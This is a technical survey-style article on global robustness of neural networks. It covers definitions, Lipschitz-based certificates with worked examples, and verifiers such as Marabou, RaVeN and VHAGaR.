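# Global robustness and certified Lipschitz bounds for neural networks

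## What are global robustness and the Lipschitz constant of a network?

A neural network is globally robust when a guarantee about small changes to its input holds over the whole input domain. Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L such that moving the input by a distance r moves the output by at most L times r. Because this limit applies to every pair of inputs, it is a global guarantee. Computing the constant exactly is hard, so most work in the field concerns certified Lipschitz bounds, which are provably at least as large as the true constant.

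### Networks, scores and distances

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and, except in the last layer, applies an activation function to each entry of the result. The usual activation in this literature is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), relu(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry belongs to one unit, or neuron, and a ReLU unit is active when the input to its ReLU is positive. In a classifier, the last layer outputs a vector of scores, one for each class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score. The margin of a prediction is that score minus the highest score of any other class.

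Whether a change is small depends on the norm used to measure it. The Euclidean norm of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the maximum norm is the largest absolute value among its entries. If every pixel of a 784-pixel image shifts by 0.1, the maximum norm of the change is 0.1 and its Euclidean norm is 2.8. Because the two can differ this much, a robustness radius means little unless the norm is stated.

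### Adversarial examples and local robustness

Interest in the subject goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used optimization to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. For every network and sample they studied, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original, which they called an adversarial example. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly.

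That contrast is the main argument for proofs over tests. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image will rarely hit, so many successful random trials are weak evidence that no failure lies nearby. Larger and newer models have the same weakness. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) had full access to Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, and made it report a different object in 38% of image pairs by changing each pixel by at most 1.6% of its range.

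Most verification work aims to prove local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input x for a radius ε if it predicts the same class at every point within distance ε of x. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to be certifiable, distinguishes two ways of establishing this property. A verification procedure takes a radius and decides whether the classifier is robust for that radius, while a certification procedure returns a radius for which the classifier is guaranteed to be robust.

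Researchers usually summarize such results over a test set. Verified robust accuracy, also called certified robust accuracy, is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a stated radius. A network can also be certified as robust at an input it misclassifies, so *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports the share of certified points separately. In a typical entry, *LipNeXt* (2026) lists an older network, AOL Large, with a plain accuracy of 71.6% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Its certified robust accuracy is 64.0% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, 56.4% at 72/255 and 49.0% at 108/255. Each certified figure is a lower limit on the share of those test images at which the network is correct and robust at that radius, because a certifier can fail to prove robustness where it holds.

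A figure of 64.0% establishes robustness only within the balls around the test images that passed. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, give three reasons why adding more test points does not close the gap: the input space has too many dimensions for a finite set of neighbourhoods to cover it, robustness in some neighbourhoods does not imply robustness in others, and each local proof takes time. To illustrate the first reason, consider a ball of radius 0.1 in the maximum norm around a 784-pixel image. It fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the pixel space, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸. The balls around ten thousand test images together fill at most about 10⁻⁵⁴⁴.

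Most of that space is meaningless noise, and a test set does support a statistical estimate for new inputs from the same source, but the estimate can be rough. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, then tried to prove local robustness at 100 test images for each. Accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. At a maximum-norm radius of 0.007, the share of images with a proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. They also split the 100 inputs into halves and tested whether networks that did well on one half did well on the other. The lowest correlation was 96.6% on MNIST, but 31.1% on images of the surface of Mars, where the task was to spot frost. Some of that weakness may be sampling noise, since each half had only 50 inputs.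 Even so, a network's accuracy was not a reliable guide to its certified robustness in these experiments, and on the Mars images, neither were the certification results from a different set of inputs.

A global guarantee would replace the estimate with a condition on all pairs of nearby inputs. Requiring any two inputs within distance ε to get the same class would rule out every useful classifier, because some inputs lie right next to a decision boundary. The definitions in use therefore either cover only predictions with a large enough margin or let the classifier abstain.

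### The Lipschitz constant

For a function f on a domain Ω, and a chosen norm on each side, the Lipschitz constant is the least upper limit of the ratio

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖

over all pairs of different points x and y in Ω. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, follows the common usage in which the constant is global if Ω is the entire input space and local if Ω is some smaller open region, such as a ball around one image. The local constant can never exceed the global one, since it ranges over fewer pairs.

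We can't check every pair of inputs individually, but for a ReLU network we don't have to, because the function is piecewise linear. Once we fix which units are active, each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, so the network reduces to a series of multiplications and additions. The input space therefore divides into finitely many regions with flat sides, and on each region f(x) = Tx + t for some fixed matrix T and vector t. The matrix T is the Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input. When f has a single output, T has a single row, which is the gradient.

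On a convex domain, the Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of T over all the regions. Here the norm of a matrix means the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, which for Euclidean lengths is the spectral norm. The argument has two halves:

- The constant cannot be smaller. Inside the region with the largest norm one can take a short step in the direction that T stretches most, and the output then moves by exactly that factor times the step.
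- Nor can it be larger. Draw a straight line between any two inputs. The line crosses finitely many regions, and on each piece the output moves by at most the norm of that region's matrix times the length of the piece. Adding up the pieces gives at most the largest norm times the whole distance.

The second half uses convexity, since the line has to stay inside the domain. Splittgerber proves the result for piecewise linear networks in general. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) proves a version for any Lipschitz function, using a generalized Jacobian that also covers points where the function isn't differentiable. The theorem turns an infinite problem into a finite one, but d ReLU units have up to 2^d activation patterns, and finding the exact constant is NP-hard.

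### An example small enough to solve by hand

Take two inputs, three ReLU units and one output:

f(x1, x2) = relu(2x1 − 1) − relu(−2x1 − 1) + 2 relu(x2)

The rows of the first weight matrix are (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1), the biases are −1, −1 and 0, and the output weights are 1, −1 and 2. The first unit is active when x1 is above 1/2, the second when x1 is below −1/2, and the third when x2 is positive. The first two units are never active together, so only six of the eight activation patterns occur, each in one region of the input space.

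| Gradient of f (Euclidean length) | x2 below 0 | x2 above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 below −1/2 | (2, 0), length 2 | (2, 2), length 2.83 |
| x1 between −1/2 and 1/2 | (0, 0), length 0 | (0, 2), length 2 |
| x1 above 1/2 | (2, 0), length 2 | (2, 2), length 2.83 |

The network's true Euclidean Lipschitz constant is the largest entry, the square root of 8, or about 2.83. In the maximum norm the constant is 4, because moving both inputs up by r in a (2, 2) region raises the output by 4r. The local constant can be lower. On the strip where x1 is between −1/2 and 1/2, the Euclidean constant is 2.

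Such a table is impractical for networks of realistic size, so one computes lower and upper bounds on the constant instead. The length of the gradient at any actual input gives a lower bound. At (0, 1) the length is 2, so the constant is at least 2, and the input (1, 1) raises this bound to 2.83. A certified upper bound comes from an argument that covers every case that can occur, and perhaps some that cannot. For example, suppose we ignore the fact that the first two units are never active together and allow all eight activation patterns. With all three units active, the gradient would be (4, 2), which has length 4.47. No input produces this gradient, but 4.47 is still a valid upper bound because the eight patterns include those of the six real regions.

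A lower bound on the Lipschitz constant taken from the slope at a sampled point can be wrong if the network is not differentiable there. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x), which equals x and so has slope 1 everywhere. At x = 0 both ReLUs are at their kinks, where PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU to zero. It therefore returns 2 as the slope of the whole function, which is above the true constant. In exact arithmetic, the network is differentiable at a randomly chosen point with probability one. Splittgerber notes that with rounding on a real computer, the risk of hitting a non-differentiable point is very small but no longer zero.

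### From a Lipschitz constant to a robustness radius

A Lipschitz bound becomes a robustness certificate once one compares it with the margin. The standard form is due to Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Let the whole score vector be L-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, let i be the predicted class and j any other, and let the input move by δ. The difference between score i and score j is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in place i, −1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the difference changes by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖. (In the worst case the whole movement of the score vector goes into lowering score i and raising score j by equal amounts.) The difference starts at the margin m or higher. It therefore stays positive, for every j at once, as long as

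‖δ‖ < m / (√2 · L)

With m = 3 and L = 2, the radius is 3 / 2.83, or about 1.06. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, derive the same rule for the maximum norm, with 2 in place of √2 and L as the constant for that norm. Many classifiers end in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities without changing their order, so one can take both m and L from the scores before the softmax.

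Bounding each score difference directly often gives a tighter bound than √2 · L. If L_sub bounds the Lipschitz constant of the network before its last layer, and w_i and w_j are the last layer's weight rows for two classes, then the difference between their scores changes at a rate of at most L_sub times the length of w_i − w_j. Tsuzuku and colleagues also describe this variant and use it in their experiments.

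In the example network, a tighter Lipschitz bound certifies a larger radius. If the output is the score of class A minus the score of class B, and A is predicted when the output is positive, only one difference has to be controlled and the √2 drops out. At (1, 1) the output is 3, so the true constant of 2.83 certifies a radius of 1.06. This is close to the best possible, since the nearest input that loses class A is (0.5, 0), at a distance of 1.12. The looser bound of 4.47 certifies a radius of 0.67, which is valid but smaller than necessary. Only upper bounds can certify a radius. The lower bound of 2 would give 1.5, which is false because class A is already lost at 1.12.

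Szegedy and colleagues observed in 2013 that small upper bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large ones do not show that any exist. The true constant may be far lower than the bound, or the steep part of the function may be far from the input in question. A local constant addresses the second possibility and can certify a larger radius, though only inside the region where it holds. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) point out in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that a local bound must be computed again for every new input, whereas a global bound can be computed once, in advance, after which each certificate takes almost no further computation.

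The same L applies to every input, including those not in any test set. The margin between the network's top two scores, divided by √2 · L, is a radius within which the prediction, right or wrong, cannot change. The margin has no guaranteed minimum, and both it and the radius shrink towards zero for inputs close to a decision boundary.

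## Why can a classifier not be robust at every input, and which definitions avoid the problem?

The obvious way to make local robustness global is to demand it at every input:

‖x − y‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(x) = class(y), for all x and y in the domain

If the domain is connected, a classifier can satisfy this definition only by giving every input the same class, and better training can't change that. *Boosting the Robustness Verification of DNN by Identifying the Achilles's Heel* (2018) stated the definition and called it "almost impossible" to satisfy, but for a less basic reason, that most networks have adversarial examples.

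### The impossibility proof

Suppose a classifier on a convex domain, such as the cube of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, assigns class A to input a and class B to input b. The straight line from a to b can be divided by equally spaced points at most ε apart, with a and b as the first and last points. Since a and b have different classes, some two consecutive points must also have different classes. Those points are at most ε apart, which violates the definition. The same argument works for every positive ε, because a smaller ε only requires more points.

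Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove the same result by locating a point on the line where the class changes. Their example has a single feature and five training points: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 with label 0, and 0.7 and 1 with label 1. A standard software library fits a linear rule that predicts class 1 when 0.93198992x − 0.64735516 is at least zero. The rule classifies all five points correctly, and its prediction changes at x ≈ 0.6946. The classifier is not robust at that input for any positive radius. Testing the training points with a radius below 0.0054 would not reveal this, because the nearest one, 0.7, is 0.0054 away from the change.

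The proof only requires the domain to contain a chain of inputs from a to b in steps of at most ε. Every connected domain has such a chain, even if it isn't convex. (The inputs reachable from a in such steps form an open set, as do the unreachable ones, and a connected domain can't be split into two non-empty open sets.) If the domain consists of separate pieces more than ε apart, no such chain links them, and a classifier can give each piece its own class.

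For discrete inputs, whether a classifier can be robust everywhere depends on how ε compares with the smallest possible change. Izza and Marques-Silva consider categorical features and define the distance between two inputs as the number of features on which they differ. A radius below 1 allows no change, so the definition holds trivially. With a radius of 1 or more, any input can be reached from any other by changing one feature at a time, so a classifier that predicts more than one class cannot be robust at every input. The same is true of digital images. If pixel values are multiples of 1/255, a maximum-norm radius below 1/255 allows no change, and robustness at a radius of 1/255 or more cannot be guaranteed everywhere.

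Some fairness-checking methods deliberately use gaps in the domain. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier methods that split the input space by categorical features and compare only inputs within the same part. The class must then be constant within each part, so it can't depend on the continuous features. In image classification, every feature is continuous, so a classifier could meet this requirement only by giving every image the same class.

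Real data may also have gaps between classes. Leino and colleagues prove that if a classifier is locally robust with radius ε at every point of some set, then any two of those points with different predictions are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, the midpoint between them would have to be assigned both classes. Conversely, if the differently labelled points of a finite set are more than 2ε apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest point in the set is robust with radius ε at all of them. So the impossibility proof does not rule out a classifier that is robust at every natural photograph, provided that photographs of different classes are far enough apart. The classifier's prediction must still change somewhere between them.

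### Bounding the change in the scores

One repair compares scores instead of classes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call a network globally robust in a region D if, for all x and y in D,

‖x − y‖ ≤ ε ⇒ |sᵢ(x) − sᵢ(y)| < β for every class i

where sᵢ is the score of class i and β is the largest tolerated change. The idea comes from *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an algorithm for proving properties of ReLU networks. Katz and colleagues give two reasons for preferring it to local robustness. A single choice of ε and β covers the whole region, whereas a sensible local radius differs from input to input. And two inputs on either side of a decision boundary only need similar scores, so the boundary no longer makes the property unsatisfiable.

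This definition still allows a small change in the scores to flip the class. If two classes have scores of 0.51 and 0.49, a change of 0.02 in each swaps them, and the definition allows this for any β above 0.02. Izza and Marques-Silva raise this objection, as do Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, who argue that what matters for a classifier is whether its classification changes. The definition can also be too strict, since it forbids large score changes deep inside a class, where they would not change the prediction. β also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the required β by ten but changes no prediction. These objections are much weaker when the output values themselves matter, as in a controller that sets a steering angle.

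### Letting the classifier abstain

Leino and colleagues keep the comparison of classes but add an output ⊥, with which the classifier declines to predict. Their condition is

‖x − y‖ ≤ ε ⇒ F(x) = F(y), or F(x) = ⊥, or F(y) = ⊥

where F(x) is the output for x. Regions with different classes must now lie more than ε apart, with abstention in between. One can build such a classifier from any existing one by giving an answer only where the original class is constant within ε/2. To see why half the radius is enough, take two answered inputs at most ε apart. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of both, so it has the class of each, and the two classes must be the same.

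With ε = 0.1, the one-feature classifier would abstain on inputs between about 0.645 and 0.745. That interval includes the training point 0.7, which the classifier previously classified correctly.

In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) give a similar method for arbitrary classifiers, which is to prove that the prediction is stable in part of the input space and abstain elsewhere. They also object that the definition can't be used to assess an existing classifier without a ⊥ output, because the classifier has to be changed first.

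A more serious weakness is that a classifier that always abstains satisfies the condition, as Leino and colleagues acknowledge. They want the classifier to abstain only on inputs unlike the data, but this is a goal for training and not part of the definition. The definition also doesn't remove boundaries. If we count ⊥ as one more class, the impossibility proof still applies, so some inputs that the classifier answers lie arbitrarily close to inputs on which it abstains. An attacker who can move an input by up to ε can't change one answer to another but may be able to make the classifier abstain. This is tolerable if a person can take over, but less so if the system has to act at once.

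### Requiring a minimum margin

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen leave the classifier unchanged and apply the condition only where it is confident enough. Their measure of confidence is the margin. A classifier is δ-globally robust for class c if

class(x) = c and margin at x ≥ δ ⇒ class(x′) = c for every permitted perturbation x′ of x

The permitted perturbations can be a ball in the maximum norm or a range of brightness changes, shifts or rotations. With a larger δ, the definition covers fewer inputs, so it is easier to satisfy. The goal is therefore to find the smallest δ for which the definition holds, called the minimal globally robust bound. A targeted version forbids only certain changes of class, so it might allow a perturbed image of a dog to be classified as a cat but not as a truck.

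Unlike the abstention definition, this one can be used to grade any classifier that outputs scores. However, if the minimal bound is higher than the margin of every real photograph, the guarantee covers no photographs. Noise can cause this, since one meaningless pixel pattern with a large margin and a nearby change of class is enough to raise the bound for its whole class. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept this limitation because a formal description of the meaningful inputs generally does not exist, and a guarantee over all inputs includes the meaningful ones.

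### Softmax confidence on one input or on both

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues measure confidence by the highest softmax probability, written conf(x), and require for all x and y that

‖x − y‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ ⇒ class(x) = class(y)

Each feature can have its own tolerance instead of sharing a single ε. The same formula expresses fairness with a different condition on the pair of inputs. Fairness here means that changing only a sensitive attribute, such as gender, must not change a confident decision.

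A confidence threshold τ between 0 and 1 has the same problem with units as a margin, although it looks easier to interpret. Multiplying all scores by ten raises the network's confidence everywhere without changing any of its predictions. A network whose confidence never exceeds τ satisfies the property but has no guarantee of robustness at any input.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, argue that the 2024 condition is often too strict. Suppose a network labels an image a dog with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels turns this into a cat with 60%. At a threshold of 80% the condition counts this as a violation, although a system that rejects every prediction below 80% would never act on the cat. Their symmetric version requires confidence on both inputs:

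‖x − y‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ and conf(y) > τ ⇒ class(x) = class(y)

A network that satisfies the one-input version at some threshold also satisfies the symmetric version at that threshold and every higher one. The converse fails, as they show with a network that has one input x and the two scores x and 0. It predicts class 0 when x is at least zero and class 1 otherwise. Its confidence is at least 0.75 when x is at least ln 3, about 1.0986, or at most −ln 3. With τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5, the symmetric version holds because confident inputs of different classes are at least 2.197 apart. The one-input version fails because the network confidently puts 1.1 in class 0 but puts −0.4, which is 1.5 away, in class 1 with a confidence of 0.60.

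For this network, the one-input version begins to hold at a confidence threshold of about 0.82, which puts every confident input more than 1.5 from the boundary at zero. The symmetric version begins to hold at about 0.68, because it only requires a distance of 0.75 on each side.

A classifier that outputs ⊥ whenever its confidence is τ or less satisfies the abstention definition of Leino and colleagues exactly when the underlying network satisfies the symmetric version. The value of the guarantee therefore depends on how a system handles unconfident predictions. If the system acts on every prediction, the cat prediction made with 60% confidence is still an error.

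### Restricting the guarantee to realistic inputs

Another option is to require robustness only for meaningful inputs, not for noise. Such definitions typically require that, for an input x drawn from a stated data distribution, the class is constant within ε of x with probability at least 1 − η. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the meaningful inputs with probabilistic programs, which generate inputs by making random choices. Its guarantee is "probably approximately correct", meaning that a statistical estimate is accurate to within a stated error with a stated probability.

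Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, find no agreed definition of global robustness. Some of the definitions they list are statistical summaries of the local radii at many test inputs. Calzavara and colleagues propose a measure called resilience. A classifier is resilient at a test input if it is correct and robust there and also locally robust at every input in a chosen neighbourhood. Any of these inputs could have been in the test set instead. They show why the measure is needed with a small decision tree and two nearly identical test sets. The tree's resilience is 40% on both sets, but its robustness is 40% on one and higher on the other, only because fewer of the second set's points happen to fall near a boundary.

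Izza and Marques-Silva point out that researchers who rely on a distribution have to infer it from a negligible fraction of the input space, and that a distribution makes some inputs unlikely without excluding them. They also see no clear way to build a distribution into tools that reason about all inputs at once. Relying on a distribution is also a problem for security, because a failure rate of η is an average over inputs drawn at random, while an attacker who can choose the starting image will look for one where the classifier is not robust.

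### Is certifying robustness futile?

Izza and Marques-Silva conclude from the impossibility proof that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile". They use a published definition under which a classifier is certifiably robust if, for any input, one can easily obtain a guarantee that its prediction is constant within some set around that input. No non-constant classifier on real-valued features meets this definition, because each has an input around which the prediction is not constant within any positive radius. They add that verification competitions, which sample their inputs from datasets, can report robustness only because the sampling misses such inputs, and they consider any verdict of "robust" incorrect.

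The proof is sound, but that last step doesn't follow from it. A certificate at 0.7 with a radius of 0.005 correctly guarantees that the prediction stays the same from 0.695 to 0.705. The flip at 0.6946 shows only that the same radius doesn't hold everywhere. If the radius can vary between inputs, the one-feature classifier has a positive radius at every input except the flip itself. The critique does apply to anyone who reads such local proofs as a global guarantee.

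Global guarantees are possible when the definition specifies what may happen near a boundary. The one-feature classifier satisfies the condition of Leino and colleagues over the whole real line, for a fixed ε, if it abstains in a strip around its boundary. Izza and Marques-Silva describe this approach as a move from deciding robustness to training for it, but the ε/2 construction needs no training. The network with scores x and 0 also satisfies the one-input confidence definition at a threshold of 0.82 without any change.

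A useless classifier can easily satisfy these definitions by always abstaining or never being confident. Such a certificate therefore means little unless we also know how many realistic inputs the classifier answers correctly, or with enough confidence for the certificate to cover them.

### What a Lipschitz bound implies for each definition

A certified Lipschitz bound gives a usable number for every definition that covers the whole domain, except the impossible one that requires robustness at every input. Let the score vector be L-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, and let two inputs be at most ε apart.

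- **Bounded output change.** No score changes by more than Lε, so the property holds for every β above Lε.
- **Minimum margin.** The difference between two scores changes by at most √2 · Lε, by the argument of Tsuzuku and colleagues. An input with a larger margin keeps its class, so the minimal globally robust bound is at most 1.414 Lε for every class.
- **Abstention.** It is enough to abstain when the margin is 0.707 Lε or less. If two answered inputs had different classes i and j, then sᵢ − sⱼ would have to fall from above 0.707 Lε to below −0.707 Lε, which is more than it can change.
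- **Softmax confidence.** If the top class has a probability above τ, the runner-up has less than 1 − τ, so the margin is above ln(τ / (1 − τ)). The one-input version holds once this quantity is at least 1.414 Lε, and the symmetric version once it is at least 0.707 Lε.

For L = 2 and ε = 0.1, the tolerated score change must exceed 0.2, and the minimal globally robust bound is at most 0.283. It is enough to abstain when the margin is at most 0.141. The one-input confidence property holds for thresholds of 0.57 and above, and the symmetric property holds for thresholds of 0.54 and above.

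In the example network, where the √2 again drops out, the true constant of 2.83 gives a bound of 0.283 at ε = 0.1. This is the best possible bound, because the input (0.571, 0.071) has an output of 0.283, and moving it by 0.1 to (0.5, 0) brings the output to zero, where the network no longer predicts class A. The looser Lipschitz bound of 4.47 gives 0.447, which excludes every input with an output between 0.283 and 0.447, although all of them are safe.

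A small Lipschitz constant implies a small minimal globally robust bound, but the converse is false. A network can be very steep where its margins are large and still have a small bound, because steepness far from a decision boundary does not change the predicted class. Checking a confidence property directly can therefore prove robustness even when the exact Lipschitz constant is too large to do so.

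| Definition | What it promises for inputs within ε | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Same class everywhere | The class never changes | Only constant classifiers, if the domain is connected |
| Bounded output change | No score changes by β or more | A change of class when two scores are close |
| Abstention | Two answered inputs have the same class | Losing an answer; always abstaining |
| Minimum margin δ | An input with margin δ or more keeps its class | Any change at smaller margins; a δ that no real input reaches |
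| Softmax confidence on one input | A confident input keeps its class | Any change between unconfident inputs; never being confident |
| Softmax confidence on both inputs | Two confident inputs have the same class | A confident prediction turning into an unconfident wrong one |
| Restricted to a data distribution | The class is constant around most realistic inputs | Failures at rare inputs and at inputs outside the distribution |

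## How is global robustness verified directly on a trained network?

Some verifiers do not use a Lipschitz bound, because a loose bound gives only a weak guarantee. They take a trained network, a definition of global robustness and a radius, and try either to prove that the definition holds throughout the domain or to find a pair of inputs that violates it.

### Why one run is not enough

A single run can violate local robustness. If an image x belongs to class A, any nearby image that the network puts in class B is a violation. A global definition has no fixed x, so when the network puts an image in class B with 95% confidence, we have to compare that output with the output for a nearby image to find a violation. Because a violation consists of two runs, global robustness is a two-safety property. Athavale and colleagues point out that a bound on the Lipschitz constant is also a two-safety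 property, because it compares the outputs at two inputs.

Most verifiers analyze one run of one network, but global robustness compares two runs. Self-composition turns this into a single-run problem. It makes a second copy of the network with the same weights, feeds x to the first copy and y to the second, and treats the pair as one network that maps (x, y) to (f(x), f(y)). The requirement that x and y be close then constrains the combined network's input, and the requirement that their classes agree constrains its output.

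In 2024, Athavale and colleagues did this with Marabou, a verifier developed from Reluplex. Their definition depends on softmax confidence, which Marabou could not handle, so they replaced the softmax with a linear approximation and proved a bound on its error. By adding a binary search, they can also find the lowest confidence threshold at which a network is globally robust. They tested the tool on networks with at most 15 ReLU units. Verifying a doubled network takes a lot of computation because doubling squares the maximum number of activation patterns, from about 33,000 to about a billion for 15 units.

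### Tracking the difference between the copies

A cheaper approach is to compute, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value. If we do this for each copy separately, we lose the information that the two inputs were close. In *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) illustrate the problem with a network that has two hidden units:

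h1 = relu(x1 + 0.5x2), h2 = relu(−0.5x1 + x2), output = relu(h1 − h2)

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and each can change by up to 0.1, which changes the output by at most 0.2. Computing ranges separately for each copy of the network gives a bound of 1.5 on this change, because each hidden unit, and therefore the output, lies between 0 and 1.5. This bound is 7.5 times the true value and would be the same even if the inputs could not change. Relaxing each ReLU to linear constraints in each copy gives a range 10.9 times too wide.

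The interleaving twin-network encoding adds a variable at every neuron for the difference between the two copies of the network. In the example, the input to each hidden unit changes by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so h1 and h2 also change by at most 0.15 each, and the output changes by at most 0.3, which is 1.5 times the true value. Combining the difference variables with linear constraints gives 0.275, or 1.38 times the true value.

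The same thing happens in the example network relu(2x1 − 1) − relu(−2x1 − 1) + 2 relu(x2). With both inputs between −1 and 1, its output lies between −1 and 3, so using separate ranges gives a bound of 4 on the change. Tracking differences for a maximum-norm radius of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.6, or 0.2 from each unit, while the true maximum is 0.4. The bound is still too large because the calculation allows the first two units to be active together, which also produced the impossible gradient (4, 2).

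Wang and colleagues compared their bounds with exact answers on networks that predict the fuel consumption of cars. For networks with 8 to 32 hidden neurons, the bounds were about 13% to 40% too high. At 64 hidden neurons, neither of the two exact methods finished within 24 hours, while the approximation took 50 seconds. The approximation took 3.5 hours on the largest network, an MNIST classifier with 5,824 hidden neurons. For that network, they could check the bounds only against an attack on the images in the dataset. The certified bounds were just under three times the largest change that the attack found, and the true value lies between the two.

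They also use a global bound in a safety argument. In a simulation, a car follows another car and a network estimates the distance from camera images. An analysis of the controller shows that the car stays safe if the estimate is never off by more than 0.14. The network's largest error on its dataset was 0.073, and changing every pixel by up to 2/255 provably shifts the estimate by at most 0.0568. These add up to 0.1298, which is within the limit. Local certificates could not support this argument because the images the car will see are not known in advance. However, the 0.073 was measured on known images, so only the effect of the perturbation is proven for new ones.

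RaVeN, a 2024 verifier by Banerjee, Xu and Singh, tracks differences in a similar way but makes more use of the ranges in the individual copies. For example, if a neuron's input is negative in both copies, its output is zero in both, so the difference after the ReLU is zero, however large it was before. RaVeN carries these ranges through to the output in a single pass. This is fast, but if the final range is too wide, it is impossible to tell whether the network or the approximation is the cause. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains RaVeN's method.

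### VHAGaR and the search for an exact bound

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen built VHAGaR, a verifier that computes the minimal globally robust bound, which is the smallest margin that guarantees no permitted perturbation changes an input's class. Given enough time, it converges to the exact value.

That definition covers all inputs and all perturbations, but standard optimization software cannot handle a condition that must hold for every value in a continuous range. VHAGaR therefore computes the largest margin δ at which a perturbation can still change some input's class. This differs from the smallest margin that guarantees robustness only by the precision with which the computer stores numbers.

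The search is a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with linear constraints (or, for some perturbations, quadratic ones) in which some variables can only be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input ẑ between known limits l and u, the encoding uses an output z, a variable a that is either 0 or 1, and four constraints:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ ẑ − l(1 − a)

If a = 1, these constraints force z to equal ẑ. If a = 0, they force z to be zero. They allow no other case, so they encode the ReLU exactly. VHAGaR applies these constraints to both copies of the network. It requires the first copy to predict the original class by a margin of at least δ and the second to predict a different, target class, and it maximizes δ. It repeats this for every target class and keeps the largest result.

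Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of 0-or-1 variables, so VHAGaR looks for dependencies between the two copies that let it remove some of these variables. Suppose the perturbation blackens one pixel. All other pixels are the same in both copies, and so is every first-layer neuron that does not receive the blackened pixel. In a small example with four first-layer neurons, only one receives that pixel, so the other three need one variable each instead of two. The neuron that receives the pixel gives it a positive weight, so its value can only fall or stay the same. VHAGaR passes these equalities and inequalities on to later layers. Where the perturbation implies no relation, VHAGaR solves smaller optimization problems to check whether a neuron's value is always at least as high in one copy as in the other.

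Meanwhile, an attack supplies lower bounds. It must search for both an image and a perturbation, whereas an ordinary adversarial attack starts from a given image. VHAGaR starts from as many as 10,000 inputs of the original class with widely different margins. It then follows the gradient to adjust inputs and perturbations together, raising the margins of the inputs while pushing their perturbed versions into the target class. Every success is a real violation, so its margin is a lower bound on δ, and the solver can ignore all cases with smaller margins. In one example, six inputs start with margins from 1 to 6, and all end up at 2, which is the optimum. If a neuron is in the same state, active or inactive, for more than 95% of the successful inputs, the solver also uses that state as a hint for where to start.

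From then on, the solver raises the lower bound when it finds a violation with a larger margin and lowers the upper bound when it rules out the highest remaining margins. The true value always lies between the two bounds, so the solver can be stopped at any time. For one MNIST network with 540 neurons, the bounds met after 72 seconds. When the solver used neither the dependencies nor the attack, the bounds were still far apart after ten minutes.

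With a three-hour limit, the average gap between the two bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, which Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen extended with a binary search for this comparison. They give no unit for these gaps, but the detailed results are most consistent with the networks' own score units. The scale of those scores differs a lot between networks, with the largest margin a network can reach ranging from 3.3 to 147, so the results are easier to interpret as percentages of that margin. On an MNIST network with 2,077 neurons and a maximum-norm radius of 0.05, both of VHAGaR's bounds reached 25% within five minutes, while Marabou's were 0% and 304% after three hours. A bound above 100% covers no input, and Marabou's upper bound was above 100% in all 48 cases that the main results list for both tools. The gap of 154.7 is therefore a weak standard of comparison, because it reflects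 upper bounds that are too loose to be useful.

VHAGaR does not always converge either. For a Fashion-MNIST network and a brightness increase of up to 0.1, its lower and upper bounds still averaged 17% and 52%.

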